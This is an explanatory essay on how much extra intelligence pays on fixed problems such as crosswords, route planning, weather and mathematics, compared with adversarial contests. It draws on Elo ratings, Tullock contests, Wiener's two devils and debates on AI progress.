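# Returns to intelligence in adversarial contests and on problems posed by nature

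## How does a contest differ from a problem posed by nature?

The return to intelligence is how much better an agent achieves its goal when it gets better at reasoning, predicting and planning. The agent may be a person, a company, an animal or a computer program. How large the return is, and whether it shrinks as ability grows, depends a good deal on whether the agent faces an opponent or a problem posed by nature. Gravity stays the same however good engineers become at designing bridges, but a chess player's opponent can also study and improve.

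A printed crossword is a simple example of a fixed problem, a task whose difficulty does not change in response to the agent working on it. Suppose a beginner can fill 40 of its 100 squares, then 80 after one year of practice, 95 after two, and 99 after three. The total return to those three years is 59 squares. The marginal return, the gain from the next small increase in ability, falls from 40 squares to 15 and then to 4. By then the solver is close to saturation, where more ability brings almost no further improvement.

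A poker player faces an adaptive opponent, meaning another agent that changes its behaviour in response and gains when the first agent loses. If one player folds too readily, the other can bluff more. Poker between two friends is also a zero-sum game, a contest in which one side's gain equals the other side's loss. Many contests are not zero-sum. Two rival shops can both make money, and two armies can both end a war worse off.

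These definitions assume that "more intelligent" has a clear meaning, which some philosophers doubt. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) treats intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no correct way to weight the many possible goals and environments against each other, so equally reasonable weightings could give the same system very different scores. For example, the best chess program cannot find its way to city hall, while a self-driving car can do that but cannot submit a legal chess move. The problem is less serious where abilities rise and fall together, and they allow that IQ scores may track some wider set of abilities in humans. It also matters much less within a single task, because one program can beat another at chess nine times in ten whatever either can do elsewhere.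 A claim that extra intelligence helps, or has stopped helping, therefore needs to specify the task.

### Wiener's two devils

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), the mathematician Norbert Wiener used two devils to explain how an adversary differs from nature. He pictured the scientist as playing a game against disorder, which could be either devil. The Manichaean devil, named after a religion that saw good and evil as two opposed armies, wants to win. It keeps its policy secret and changes it as soon as anyone begins to work it out. The Augustinian devil, named after the theologian who held that evil is only the absence of good, has no will of its own. Uncovering it may take everything the scientist has, but it will not then change a settled matter just to cause more confusion. Wiener placed nature on the Augustinian side and cited Einstein's remark that the Lord is subtle but not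 mean.

Wiener concluded from this that physicists' results depend on their best moments, because they can repeat an experiment for years and nature will not change in response to their methods. In chess, an alert opponent takes advantage of a single mistake, so a player's worst moments determine the result.

A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. A researcher whose experiments work one time in twenty, and who can afford a hundred of them, has a 99.4 per cent chance of at least one success. Doubling the success rate of each experiment adds only 0.6 of a percentage point. A chess player who avoids a losing mistake on 99 moves out of 100 gets through a 40-move game without one 67 per cent of the time, and halving the error rate raises that to 82 per cent. (Both figures treat the attempts as independent, which real experiments and real moves are not.)

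Wiener's contrast conflates having only one try with facing an opponent. Nature often allows another try, but a surgeon or a test pilot may get only one, and their worst moments count as much as a chess player's even though nobody is plotting against them. An opponent also searches for mistakes and changes tactics once a method begins to work. Guarding against an opponent takes effort, and Wiener thought that scientists who do so in the laboratory waste that effort, because nature does not try to trick them.

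An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* shows how an opponent changes a decision. A traveller must cross a river by one of three bridges. One is safe, another carries a 10 per cent chance of death from falling rocks, and the last carries a 20 per cent chance of a cobra bite. Nothing about the rocks or snakes is deliberately hidden, so the traveller can study them, work out the odds and take the safe bridge. The problem changes if the traveller is a fugitive and an armed pursuer is waiting at the far end of one of the bridges, certain to shoot if the fugitive crosses there. The safe bridge is then the obvious place for her to wait. The fugitive should perhaps avoid it, but the pursuer can work that out too, and any good reason for choosing a bridge is also a reason for her to wait there.

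The solution is for the fugitive to choose a bridge at random, with the right odds. If both people care only about whether the fugitive survives, and a cobra bite is always fatal, the fugitive should take the safe bridge about 30 per cent of the time, the one with rocks 33 per cent and the one with cobras 37 per cent. The fugitive takes the most dangerous bridge most often because the pursuer has the least reason to guard it. This plan gives the fugitive a survival chance of about 60 per cent whichever bridge the pursuer guards. Without a pursuer the chance would be 100 per cent, and the fugitive cannot get back to that by thinking harder.

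### From the weather to a chess opponent

Most real situations lie somewhere between the falling rocks and the pursuer. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, survey research on predictions that alter the thing they predict, and describe a way to put a number on the response:

distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε × distance between θ and θ′

Here θ and θ′ are the settings of two predictive models, and D(θ) is the pattern of outcomes when people use the model with settings θ. The sensitivity, ε, limits how much outcomes can change when one model replaces another. When ε is zero, outcomes are the same whichever model people use, so the problem stays fixed.

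Tomorrow's weather has a sensitivity of zero for practical purposes, because a better forecast does not change whether it rains. The sensitivity is not exactly zero over decades, because climate forecasts shape policies that affect later weather, as *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) points out.

Bacteria respond much more. Wiener noted that a germ may mutate, as if deliberately, just when medicine seems to have beaten it. *ESKAPE pathogens rapidly develop resistance against antibiotics in development in vitro* (2025) reports experiments with 13 antibiotics that either came into use after 2017 or were still in development. In four important disease-causing species, resistance strong enough to matter in a clinic arose within 60 days of exposure. Some of the mutations responsible already exist in wild populations, so part of the response predates the drugs.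 The experiments used laboratory cultures rather than infected patients, but they suggest that the gain from a better antibiotic wears off. Over longer periods, the same process of selection produces arms races between species.

Still, bacteria cannot foresee the next drug, and an agent that can plan can exploit this. *Stackelberg Evolutionary Games of Cancer Treatment* models a similar imbalance. The physician moves first, choosing a dose with the patient's quality of life in view, and the cancer cells then adapt by natural selection. Because only the physician can anticipate, the physician can pick treatments that steer how the tumour evolves. Foresight is useful here because the cells adapt but cannot plan a response.

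Market prices respond to forecasts through people, who can reason about them. The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped found game theory, argued in 1928 that any authoritative forecast of the economy would lead people to act in ways that changed the outcome and made the forecast wrong. Similarly, when an app predicts a clear road, drivers switch to it and the road fills up.

Morgenstern went too far in concluding from this that theory and statistics alone cannot forecast the economy, because people's reactions to a forecast do not by themselves make prediction impossible. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell the argument that Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave in 1954. Let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes the forecast ŷ, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecast comes true if R(ŷ) = ŷ. If R is continuous, this happens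 for at least one value of ŷ, because an unbroken line from the left edge of a square to the right edge must touch the diagonal. Suppose the share of a road's capacity in use is 0.8 − 0.6ŷ. A forecast of 0.2 then produces 0.68, and a forecast of 0.8 produces 0.32, but a forecast of 0.5 produces 0.5. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* adds that forecasters can always keep such predictions calibrated, so that roughly 70 per cent of the events they rate at 70 per cent happen, but warns that these forecasts are not always desirable.

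The response to a forecast may even favour the forecaster. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a film and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate two ways of predicting well, learning and steering. Learning means fitting the world as it is, and is the only option on a fixed problem. Steering means pushing the world towards outcomes that are easier to predict or more profitable.

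Where a market falls in this range also depends on who is trading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that in perfect competition, each agent treats the others as passive features of the environment. A farmer selling a few sacks of wheat takes the price as given, like the weather, but a fund that tries to buy a tenth of a company drives up the share price.

Chess is a pure contest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* uses it as the standard example of an interactive situation, in which the outcome of each agent's action depends on what all the others do. A chess opponent answers every move, tries to anticipate the next one, and gains exactly what the other player loses. Between games, the opponent can also prepare against whatever worked in the last one.

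### Hard problems and small advantages

The dispute about how powerful AI could become is partly about whether this difference keeps extra intelligence valuable. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, first published as a guest post in early 2014, the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam argued against the idea that a smarter-than-human AI would design a smarter successor, which would design a still smarter one, ever faster. His argument rests on the observation that the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size. Exact modelling of molecules is infeasible beyond a few electrons, and even the fastest approximate methods need four times the computation when the size doubles.

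If designing intelligence is like that, Naam reasoned, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor 40 per cent more intelligent than itself. The next step would add 19 per cent, and the process would level off at an overall doubling. These figures come from taking repeated square roots. √2 is about 1.41, its square root is about 1.19, and the product of the whole series approaches 2. "Twice as intelligent" needs a stated task here too, and a chart accompanying the argument defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research and development. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, replied at the time that the question resembles the Drake equation for extraterrestrial life, a chain of probabilities that nobody knows precisely enough.

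In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the independent researcher Gwern reconstructs a broader argument from Naam's posts and others like them. According to this argument, the tasks that matter become steeply harder with size, so the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. Slightly larger solutions earn slightly greater rewards, which have small long-term consequences, so AI systems, alone or together, would change little. The step about rewards is Gwern's wording. In his own post, Naam writes about how hard it is to create greater intelligence and says much less about what that intelligence would then earn.

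Gwern disputes nearly every step, arguing for example that an approximate answer is often good enough and that an AI system can obtain more computing power. Only the reply to the step about rewards concerns contests. There, Gwern argues that a small advantage on a task can have large consequences, above all in competition. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second, and an investor who does one per cent better each year can end up with a fortune. A shipping company that removes the last one or two per cent of waste from its planning gains a major advantage, because its profit margin is only a few per cent of revenue. In chess, a slight edge in choosing each move adds up to almost certain victory, which Gwern supports with a calculation about Magnus Carlsen and a chess engine.

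These illustrations don't show how often small advantages bring such large rewards. They are also compatible with much of what Naam wrote, because his argument is about how fast ability grows, while Gwern's reply is about the value of a given lead. Each further step in intelligence could be harder than the last, as Naam expects, and still bring a large reward to whoever takes it before a rival does.

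### Winning, the prize and the common good

Gwern's examples also mix three effects of greater ability: a better chance of winning, a bigger payoff for the winner, and a gain for everyone combined. A horse that becomes a fraction of a second faster may go from losing to winning, but the organisers fixed the purse beforehand. If every stable's horses improve by the same amount, their chances of winning return to what they were, and the stables have paid for the extra training. Economists would say that the private return, what one competitor gains from more ability, was high for the first stable to improve, while the social return, what everyone gains combined, was close to nothing.

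The shipping company, by contrast, can gain without anyone losing a race. Suppose it takes in 100 million pounds a year and spends 96 million. Cutting costs by 1.5 per cent saves 1.44 million, which raises its profit by 36 per cent. If all its rivals make the same saving and compete on price, the extra profit disappears, but the social return grows because every company burns less fuel, and customers benefit through lower prices.

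Self-driving cars, another of Gwern's examples, combine a fixed problem with a contest. If a machine and a human both already drive well, the machine's slightly faster reactions might prevent only a few more accidents. Gwern suggests that the same small advantage could push human drivers out of the market altogether.

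## When does more intelligence stop paying on a fixed problem?

A crossword solver who can fill 99 squares out of 100 has little left to gain, because the answer is almost complete. On other fixed problems, more intelligence stops helping while the answer is still poor. Random variation may hide what the solver needs to know, or progress may depend on something other than thought, such as laboratory time. A cleverer solver can sometimes get around a shortage of time or data, but no solver can improve on the best possible answer, such as the shortest route.

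### Close to the best possible answer

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. Computers can find very good answers, although critics of rapid AI progress often use the problem as an example of a task that defeats them, because even 20 cities allow about 61 quadrillion routes. Gwern cites a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that, by 2007, was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length. Researchers can establish this without knowing the shortest tour, by proving that no tour could be shorter than a certain distance. For a list of 85,900 cities, they have found the shortest route.

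The shipping company described above has costs of 96 million pounds and a profit of 4 million. If its routes were already this good, and all its costs rose in line with distance, a perfect route planner would save it at most about 45,500 pounds a year. That is 1.1 per cent of its profit, compared with 36 per cent for the earlier saving. The saving might not cover the cost of finding it, since cutting the last fraction of a percentage point from the distance can take enormous amounts of computation.

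This limit applies only to the problem as stated. A better planner might move the depot, or persuade customers to accept deliveries on the same day as their neighbours. Gwern gives the example of warehouse robots that are worse than people at navigating. Their owners can put lines or barcodes on the floor so that the robots can always locate themselves.

### Noise and the weather

Some of the error in a forecast would remain however good the forecaster became. Suppose that, given everything anyone can observe, an event has probability p, and a forecaster puts it at q. A common way to score the forecast is to take the squared difference between q and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average score, where lower is better, is

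p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

If p is 70 per cent, a perfect forecaster scores 0.21. Someone who says 60 per cent scores 0.22, so becoming a perfect forecaster would improve their score by only 0.01.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call the part of the error that nobody can remove irreducible error. They argue that trained people are already close to this limit in many areas, and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform them at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events. The economics writer Noah Smith quotes the passage in an essay republished by Asia Times. The formula shows that a limit exists, but only a record of actual forecasts can show how close people are to it. The limit can also move, because a forecaster who thinks to commission another poll gets more information, which on average reduces the irreducible error too.

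Weather adds a further difficulty, because small errors grow. If the error in a forecast doubles every d days, starting from a measurement error e and becoming useless at size E, the forecast stays useful for

T = d × log₂(E / e)

If the error in a weather forecast doubles every d days, halving the initial measurement error adds d days of useful forecast, however much work the halving took. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that forecasts of day-to-day weather outside the tropics and polar regions were useful for about ten days, and that cutting the initial errors to a tenth would add up to five more. A gain of five days would mean that errors double about every day and a half.

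The formula sets no limit on how far ahead forecasts can reach, but the real atmosphere may. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones, so each further halving of the error adds less time than the one before. If successive halvings added 1.5 days, then 0.75, then 0.375 and so on, they would add only three days in total. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks.

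AI has improved weather forecasts within the two-week limit. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model daily alongside its physics-based one, and reported that it was up to 20 per cent better on some measures. That year, Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim questioned the limit itself. They adjusted the starting conditions in GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, to fit its forecasts for 2020 to the weather that followed. Errors at ten days fell by 86 per cent, and the forecasts kept some skill beyond 30 days.

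Nobody could have made those forecasts at the time, because the adjustments depended on knowing what happened next. The same starting conditions reduced another AI model's errors by at most 21 per cent, so part of the gain probably came from compensating for GraphCast's flaws. The result is a reason to doubt that two weeks is a firm limit, but it doesn't show how to forecast further ahead.

Even when there is a firm limit on predicting a process, a capable agent may be able to control it or depend on it less. Gwern quotes a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann that we shall predict stable processes and control unstable ones. Controlling the weather has proved far harder than von Neumann hoped, but a farmer who installs irrigation has less need to predict rain. Smith suggests that some apparent noise may also be a pattern too complicated for people to grasp. For example,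 researchers never found simple laws that captured how people use language, yet language models learned to produce it convincingly. Smith thinks turbulence or parts of economics might turn out the same way, though this is speculation for now.

### Waiting for experiments

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asks what would run short if intelligence became plentiful. He borrows the question from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, for example, and hiring more pilots does not help if it has run out of planes.

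The essay lists five factors. Processes in the outside world take time, such as the days cells need to grow, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict much further ahead, even with vastly more computing power. People impose constraints through laws on clinical trials and their reluctance to change habits. Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

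A simple calculation shows how waiting reduces the return. Suppose developing a drug takes two years of thinking and eight years of waiting for cells, animals and patients. If the thinking goes s times faster, the project takes

2/s + 8 years

Suppose a drug project takes ten years, two of which are spent thinking. Doubling the speed of thought cuts the total to nine years, making it ten times faster cuts it to 8.2, and even instant thought leaves eight. The gains from faster thinking level off even though a ten-year wait for a drug is far from the best imaginable outcome.

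Amodei expects these limits to loosen over time, because intelligence can also be used to shorten the wait. Better experimental design might halve the eight years, and a new laboratory method might replace some of the animal studies. He estimates that biology produces about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in the field. He argues that they could come at least ten times faster with many more talented researchers.

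One piece of evidence is CRISPR, which bacteria use to defend themselves against viruses. Biologists had known of it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. This is good evidence that an idea can be missing for years after the raw material for it is available, though that is easier to see in hindsight. Amodei also observes that a small number of scientists make many of the big discoveries, often with modest funding, and takes this as a sign of skill rather than luck or money. But their repeated success may partly reflect the better students and equipment that follow a first success. Neither observation shows whether ten times as many discoveries are within reach.

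### Chollet's optimality bound

A more radical possibility is that intelligence itself has a maximum, and that people are already fairly close to it. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, argued this in a series of posts on X in March 2026. "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound," he wrote. He compared increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly round, it can get only slightly rounder.

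The conversion ratio goes back to Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and built-in knowledge into skill at new tasks. A guessing game shows why such a ratio could have a maximum. A player must find a secret whole number between one and a million by asking yes-or-no questions. Trying the numbers one by one may take 999,999 questions, but halving the range each time takes at most 20. No method can guarantee success with fewer, because 19 answers can distinguish only 524,288 possibilities.

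Anyone can calculate the bound for the game, but the comparison with a ball doesn't show how close people are to the bound for learning in general. Chollet concedes that individuals fall somewhat short of it and that machines have advantages in speed and memory, but thinks people can get most of those advantages from external tools such as computers. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, agrees that intelligence is not a single quantity like height, but considers Chollet's argument mostly wrong.

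Smith takes the possibility of a bound seriously but still expects large gains from AI. Companies can run more copies of a system by building more data centres. A computer can also look for patterns across a huge body of data at once, whereas people working together have to share what they know through speech and writing. Chollet's bound, if it exists, limits only how efficiently an agent learns from each example, so greater speed and memory can still make the agent better at reasoning and planning.

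### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the strongest evidence that greater ability can keep bringing returns on fixed problems. A conjecture does not change when better mathematicians work on it, and once someone has proved it, the only thing left to gain is perhaps a clearer proof. If the lack of an opponent were enough to keep returns low, mathematics should be one of the first places where we would see low returns.

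Instead, within a few months in 2026, AI systems, or people who relied heavily on them, solved dozens of open mathematical problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong in December, djbinder (2026) considers this unprecedented in the history of science and describes the leading AI systems as newly superhuman at solving such problems.

The solved problems include the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, so the results are hard to explain by AI companies choosing easy problems to advertise. The systems also weren't mainly searching for counterexamples, which can be easier to find than a general proof. OpenAI released results on 372 open problems on 6 October 2026, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count only 78 of them, or 21 per cent, as counterexamples.

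The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard formula estimates about 78,628. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number one counts up to. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof on 20 November 2026 after working with the company's Claude models. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reported that the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages.

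Nobody could check a proof of that length by reading it. Quanta Magazine's series *Transformation* explains that a formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) reports that Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language for writing formal proofs, and that the Lean community confirmed it is correct.

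The value of these results outside mathematics is less clear. OpenAI's October release included a faster method for the Fourier transform, which separates a signal into its frequencies. Standard methods take roughly n log n steps for n data points, and the new one replaces log n with log n raised to the power 0.9999999999999. For a billion data points, ignoring overheads, this saves far less than one step in a billion. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) doesn't expect anyone to use the method soon and knows of no direct practical application of any of the October results, but still expects some of them to have practical value once people understand the ideas in them.

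Mathematics is also unusually well suited to progress by thinking alone. A proof needs no clinical trial, the truth of a theorem does not depend on chance, and a computer can check the answer. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that the same ability would get cancer drugs to patients much sooner.

### The supply of unsolved problems

On a fixed list of problems, continued returns to intelligence depend on how many remain unsolved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, one of the twentieth century's most prolific mathematicians. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 of them changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, although some had already been solved years earlier and the site had not recorded it. Bloom hoped that modern methods would clear away the obscure problems and leave a core of interesting, difficult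 ones.

Another website, Left to Solve, lists 57,410 open problems. Many are probably of little interest, so the total exaggerates how much worthwhile work is left. OpenAI's October release is a better guide to how much its model could not yet solve. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI posed about 4,000 major open problems to the model. The company described 63 per cent of the 372 problems in the release as fully solved, which is about 234, or about 6 per cent of those it posed.

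Suppose a collection contains 1,000 equally valuable problems, spread evenly over 100 levels of difficulty. On any one problem, extra ability is worth nothing until the solver reaches the problem's level, then brings the whole reward, and is worth nothing after that. Across the collection, each level the solver gains adds ten solved problems, so the marginal return stays constant until the solver reaches the top. If 900 of the problems were spread evenly over the lowest ten levels and the rest over the other 90, the marginal return would start at 90 problems per level and then drop to about one.

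When a solver has no opponent, the return to more intelligence depends on how many valuable problems lie just beyond its present ability. A planner whose only task is to shorten an almost perfect delivery route has little to gain from more intelligence, while a mathematician who has settled one conjecture can start on a harder one.

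## How does a small gap in skill become a near-certain win?

When a solver has an opponent, the return to more intelligence depends on the opponent's ability as well as the solver's own. The rating system that chess players have used for decades predicts a game's result from the difference in skill between the two players, and the same formula shows how much a little more skill would change that prediction.

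### From playing strength to ratings

The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry described it in 1952, unaware that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had introduced it in 1929, according to Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*. The model gives each player one positive number, their playing strength. If the two strengths are a and b, the first player wins with probability

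a / (a + b)

A player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 three times in four. A player of strength 300 beats a player of strength 100 just as often, because only the ratio of their strengths matters.

The Elo rating, which chess federations use to rank players, is the logarithm of playing strength on a stretched scale:

R = 400 × log₁₀(strength)

If D is the first player's rating minus the second's, then b/a equals 10^(−D/400). Dividing the top and bottom of a/(a + b) by a gives 1/(1 + b/a), so

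E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

E is the expected score, the probability of winning plus half the probability of drawing. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) uses the same relationship to compare AI systems that play board games. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, whether the competitors are chess players or, as in *ArtifactArena* (2026), artifacts that AI models have built.

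| Rating lead (D) | Expected score (E) | Gain from another 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 14.0 percentage points |
| 100 | 64% | 12.0 |
| 200 | 76% | 8.9 |
| 400 | 91% | 3.8 |
| 800 | 99% | 0.4 |

### Where an extra point is worth most

The last column of the table is the marginal return in steps of 100 points. For a very small improvement, the marginal return is the slope of the curve:

dE/dD = (ln 10 / 400) × E(1 − E)

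E(1 − E) is largest when E is one half, so the slope is greatest when the two players are equally good. An extra rating point then adds about 0.14 percentage points to the expected score. With a lead of 800 points, it adds about a twenty-fifth as much.

The marginal return to skill therefore stays high against an equal rival. If two players rated 1500 both study until they reach 2500, each still scores 50 per cent against the other. If only one of them then gained another 100 points, that player's expected score would rise by 14 percentage points. Unlike the crossword solver, who soon ran short of empty squares, the chess players can keep benefiting from more skill as long as the game leaves room for better play.

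Returns to skill level off once a player has a large lead, much as they do on a fixed problem. A player who is 800 points ahead already scores 99 per cent, so further study can add at most one percentage point. Returns are also small for a player who is far behind. Someone 800 points down who gains 100 points raises their score from 1.0 per cent to 1.7 per cent. As that player catches up, each further 100 points adds more than the last, until the two are about level.

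The marginal return to ability peaks when players are evenly matched only if ability is measured in rating points. If it is measured in playing strength, the marginal return against a given rival falls from the start. Against a rival of strength 4, going from strength 1 to 2 raises the chance of winning from 20 to 33 per cent, while going from 4 to 5 raises it only from 50 to 56 per cent. Which pattern applies in practice depends on whether more intelligence adds a fixed amount to a player's strength or multiplies it, and we can't tell which from the formula.

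### Adding up small edges

A lead in rating can build up from many small decisions. In a simple model, two rivals contest a series of independent decisions, and whoever wins the majority wins the contest. If the better rival wins each decision 52 per cent of the time, they win about 66 per cent of contests with 101 decisions, about 90 per cent of those with 1,001, and all but about three in 100,000 of those with 10,001.

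A small gap in skill becomes a near-certain win over many decisions because the expected lead grows in proportion to the number of decisions, while the typical random swing grows only with its square root. If the better rival wins 52 per cent of decisions on average, it expects to finish about 4 ahead after 101 decisions, but luck typically moves the result by about 10. After 10,001 decisions, the expected lead is about 400 and the typical swing is about 100. A rival that wins 51 per cent needs about four times as many decisions to be equally certain of winning.

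The same arithmetic applies to a series of games. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of about 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, probably the top-rated chess engine in 2016. The gap of 476 points implies an expected score of 94 per cent for the engine. Over a five-game match that becomes a 99.8 per cent chance of winning, or one lost match in 500. (The calculation treats a 94 per cent score as 94 per cent wins, which ignores draws.)

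Repetition also increases the benefit of extra skill between closely matched players and reduces it for a player who is already far ahead. If one of two equal players gains 100 points, their expected score in a single game rises from 50 to 64 per cent, while their chance of winning a five-game match, again ignoring draws, rises from 50 to 75 per cent. For a player already 400 points ahead, another 100 points adds 3.8 percentage points to the expected score in a single game, but only half a percentage point to the chance of winning the match.

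Real decisions are rarely independent. An investor may make thousands of trades that all rest on the same view of interest rates, and a chess player who misunderstands one kind of position will keep making related mistakes. If the correlation between every pair of decisions is just 0.01, 10,001 decisions reduce luck only about as much as 99 independent ones would, and the better rival wins about 65 per cent of the time instead of almost always. A chess game also isn't decided by who makes the better move more often, since one blunder can undo forty good moves. The calculation explains why small edges can add up, but measuring how much they do requires actual results.

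### Contests with more or less luck

Economists use an almost identical formula for contests such as lobbying. In the version that the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980, one side brings x to the contest and the other brings y, and the first side wins with probability

x^r / (x^r + y^r)

In economics, x and y usually stand for effort or money, but they can also stand for ability. The number r measures how decisive the contest is. *Optimal tie-breaking rules* (2023) notes that the result depends only on the ratio of x to y. Setting a = x^r and b = y^r turns Tullock's formula into the Bradley–Terry model, with a rating lead of 400 × r × log₁₀(x/y).

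The Elo and Tullock formulas match because both can describe a contest in which each side's performance is its ability plus some luck, and the better performance wins. Berg derives the Elo formula this way in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, using a particular bell-like curve for the luck. *Inside the West Wing* (2022) derives Tullock's formula by modeling an official who compares imperfect evidence from two lobbyists and picks the side that looks better supported.

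A raffle has an r of 1. Someone with 11 tickets against a rival's 10 has a 10 per cent advantage but wins only 52 per cent of the time. If r is 10, the same advantage wins 72 per cent of the time, and if r is 50, it wins 99 per cent. When the rivals are equal, a 1 per cent improvement adds about r/4 percentage points to the chance of winning, which is 0.25 points in the raffle and 2.5 when r is 10. The gains also run out sooner in a more decisive contest. Having twice as much as the rival wins 67 per cent of raffles but 99.9 per cent of contests with an r of 10, which leaves almost nothing to gain from having three times as much.

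Jerdee and Newman add a kind of luck that skill cannot overcome. In their model, a coin toss decides some share of contests, and the better player has an advantage only in the rest. If that share is 20 per cent, even an infinitely good player wins only 90 per cent of the time.

They fitted the model to results from six sports and games. For two players a typical distance apart in skill, they estimate that the better one wins about 66 per cent of the time in tournament Scrabble, 76 per cent in online chess and 85 per cent in the video game Super Smash Bros. Melee. They found little evidence of the coin-toss kind of luck in these games, but could not rule it out with their data. The figures also depend on which players are included. A chess tournament open only to masters has less predictable results than chess as a whole, because the players are closer in skill.

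### How well the formula predicts results

The International Chess Federation (FIDE) has records of millions of games, so the formula is easy to test. *The Elo rating system* (Sonas, 2011) examined 1.54 million games from 2007 to 2010. The results closely followed the predicted curve only after Sonas shrank every rating gap to five-sixths of its official size. Players with a 240-point lead, for example, scored about 76 per cent instead of the predicted 80.

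The mismatch then grew. *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas, 2024) reports that players with a 200-point lead had scored only 68 per cent over the previous five years, although the formula predicts 76. Among players rated between 1000 and 2000, differences in performance were only about 60 per cent as large as the ratings implied. Sonas mainly blames the way FIDE calculated initial ratings. New players, many of them young, started with ratings that were too low and then took points from established players.

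In March 2024 FIDE compressed the lower ratings, adding about 400 points to ratings near 1000. *FIDE Ratings Revisited* (vladchess, 2025) reports that the average rating was still falling by about a point a month in mid-2025, so the cause may not have gone away. The problem seems to lie much more in the ratings that go into the formula than in the shape of the curve.

Results are similar in other games. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight sets of results, including tennis, Go and votes on which chatbot answered better. The data rejected the model in all eight, partly because a single number does not fully describe a player. In six of the eight, simple Elo-type ratings still predicted results better than more elaborate systems did. Most players had played too few games for the elaborate systems to estimate particular match-ups well.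 The model is therefore a useful approximation, at least for gaps that come up often.

Large gaps are harder to check because games between such unequal players are rare. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) reports from Sonas's research that between January 2022 and April 2023, players rated 2600 to 2799 scored 192 points from 199 games against opponents rated below 2000. That is 96.5 per cent, where FIDE's table predicts nearly 100. Part of the shortfall probably comes from underrated opponents. The choice of curve also matters more when the gap is large. Elo first assumed that luck follows a normal distribution, and with his usual settings a player 800 points behind would score about 0.2 per cent, compared with 1 per cent under the modern formula.

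If A has odds of ten to one against B, and B has the same odds against C, the formula gives A odds of a hundred to one against C, even if A and C have never met. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows that multiplying odds in this way can fail even without a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. For example, A might beat both B and C 55 per cent of the time, while B beats C 95 per cent of the time. If everyone plays everyone equally often, B scores the most points and gets the highest rating, although A beats B more often than not.

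Gwern's comparison of Carlsen and Komodo depends on this kind of extrapolation. Engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines, and adding 100 points to every engine's rating would not change the predicted results of those games. The true gap between Carlsen and Komodo could therefore differ from 476 points. If it were 100 points smaller, Komodo's expected score would be 90 per cent per game, and its chance of winning a five-game match would still be about 99 per cent.

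Because ratings have no fixed zero, they can also hide an improvement that everyone shares. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, studied 3.9 million games from before and after autumn 2020, when much stronger chess engines became freely available. Draws are more common between stronger players, and the share of draws rose from about 24 to 28 per cent. By this measure, players rated 2000 after the pandemic performed like players rated 2144 before it. Yet the median rating fell from 1951 to 1928. The data do not show who trained with the new engines, but this pattern would be expected if most players got better and few gained an advantage over the others.

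## How much skill does extra computing power buy?

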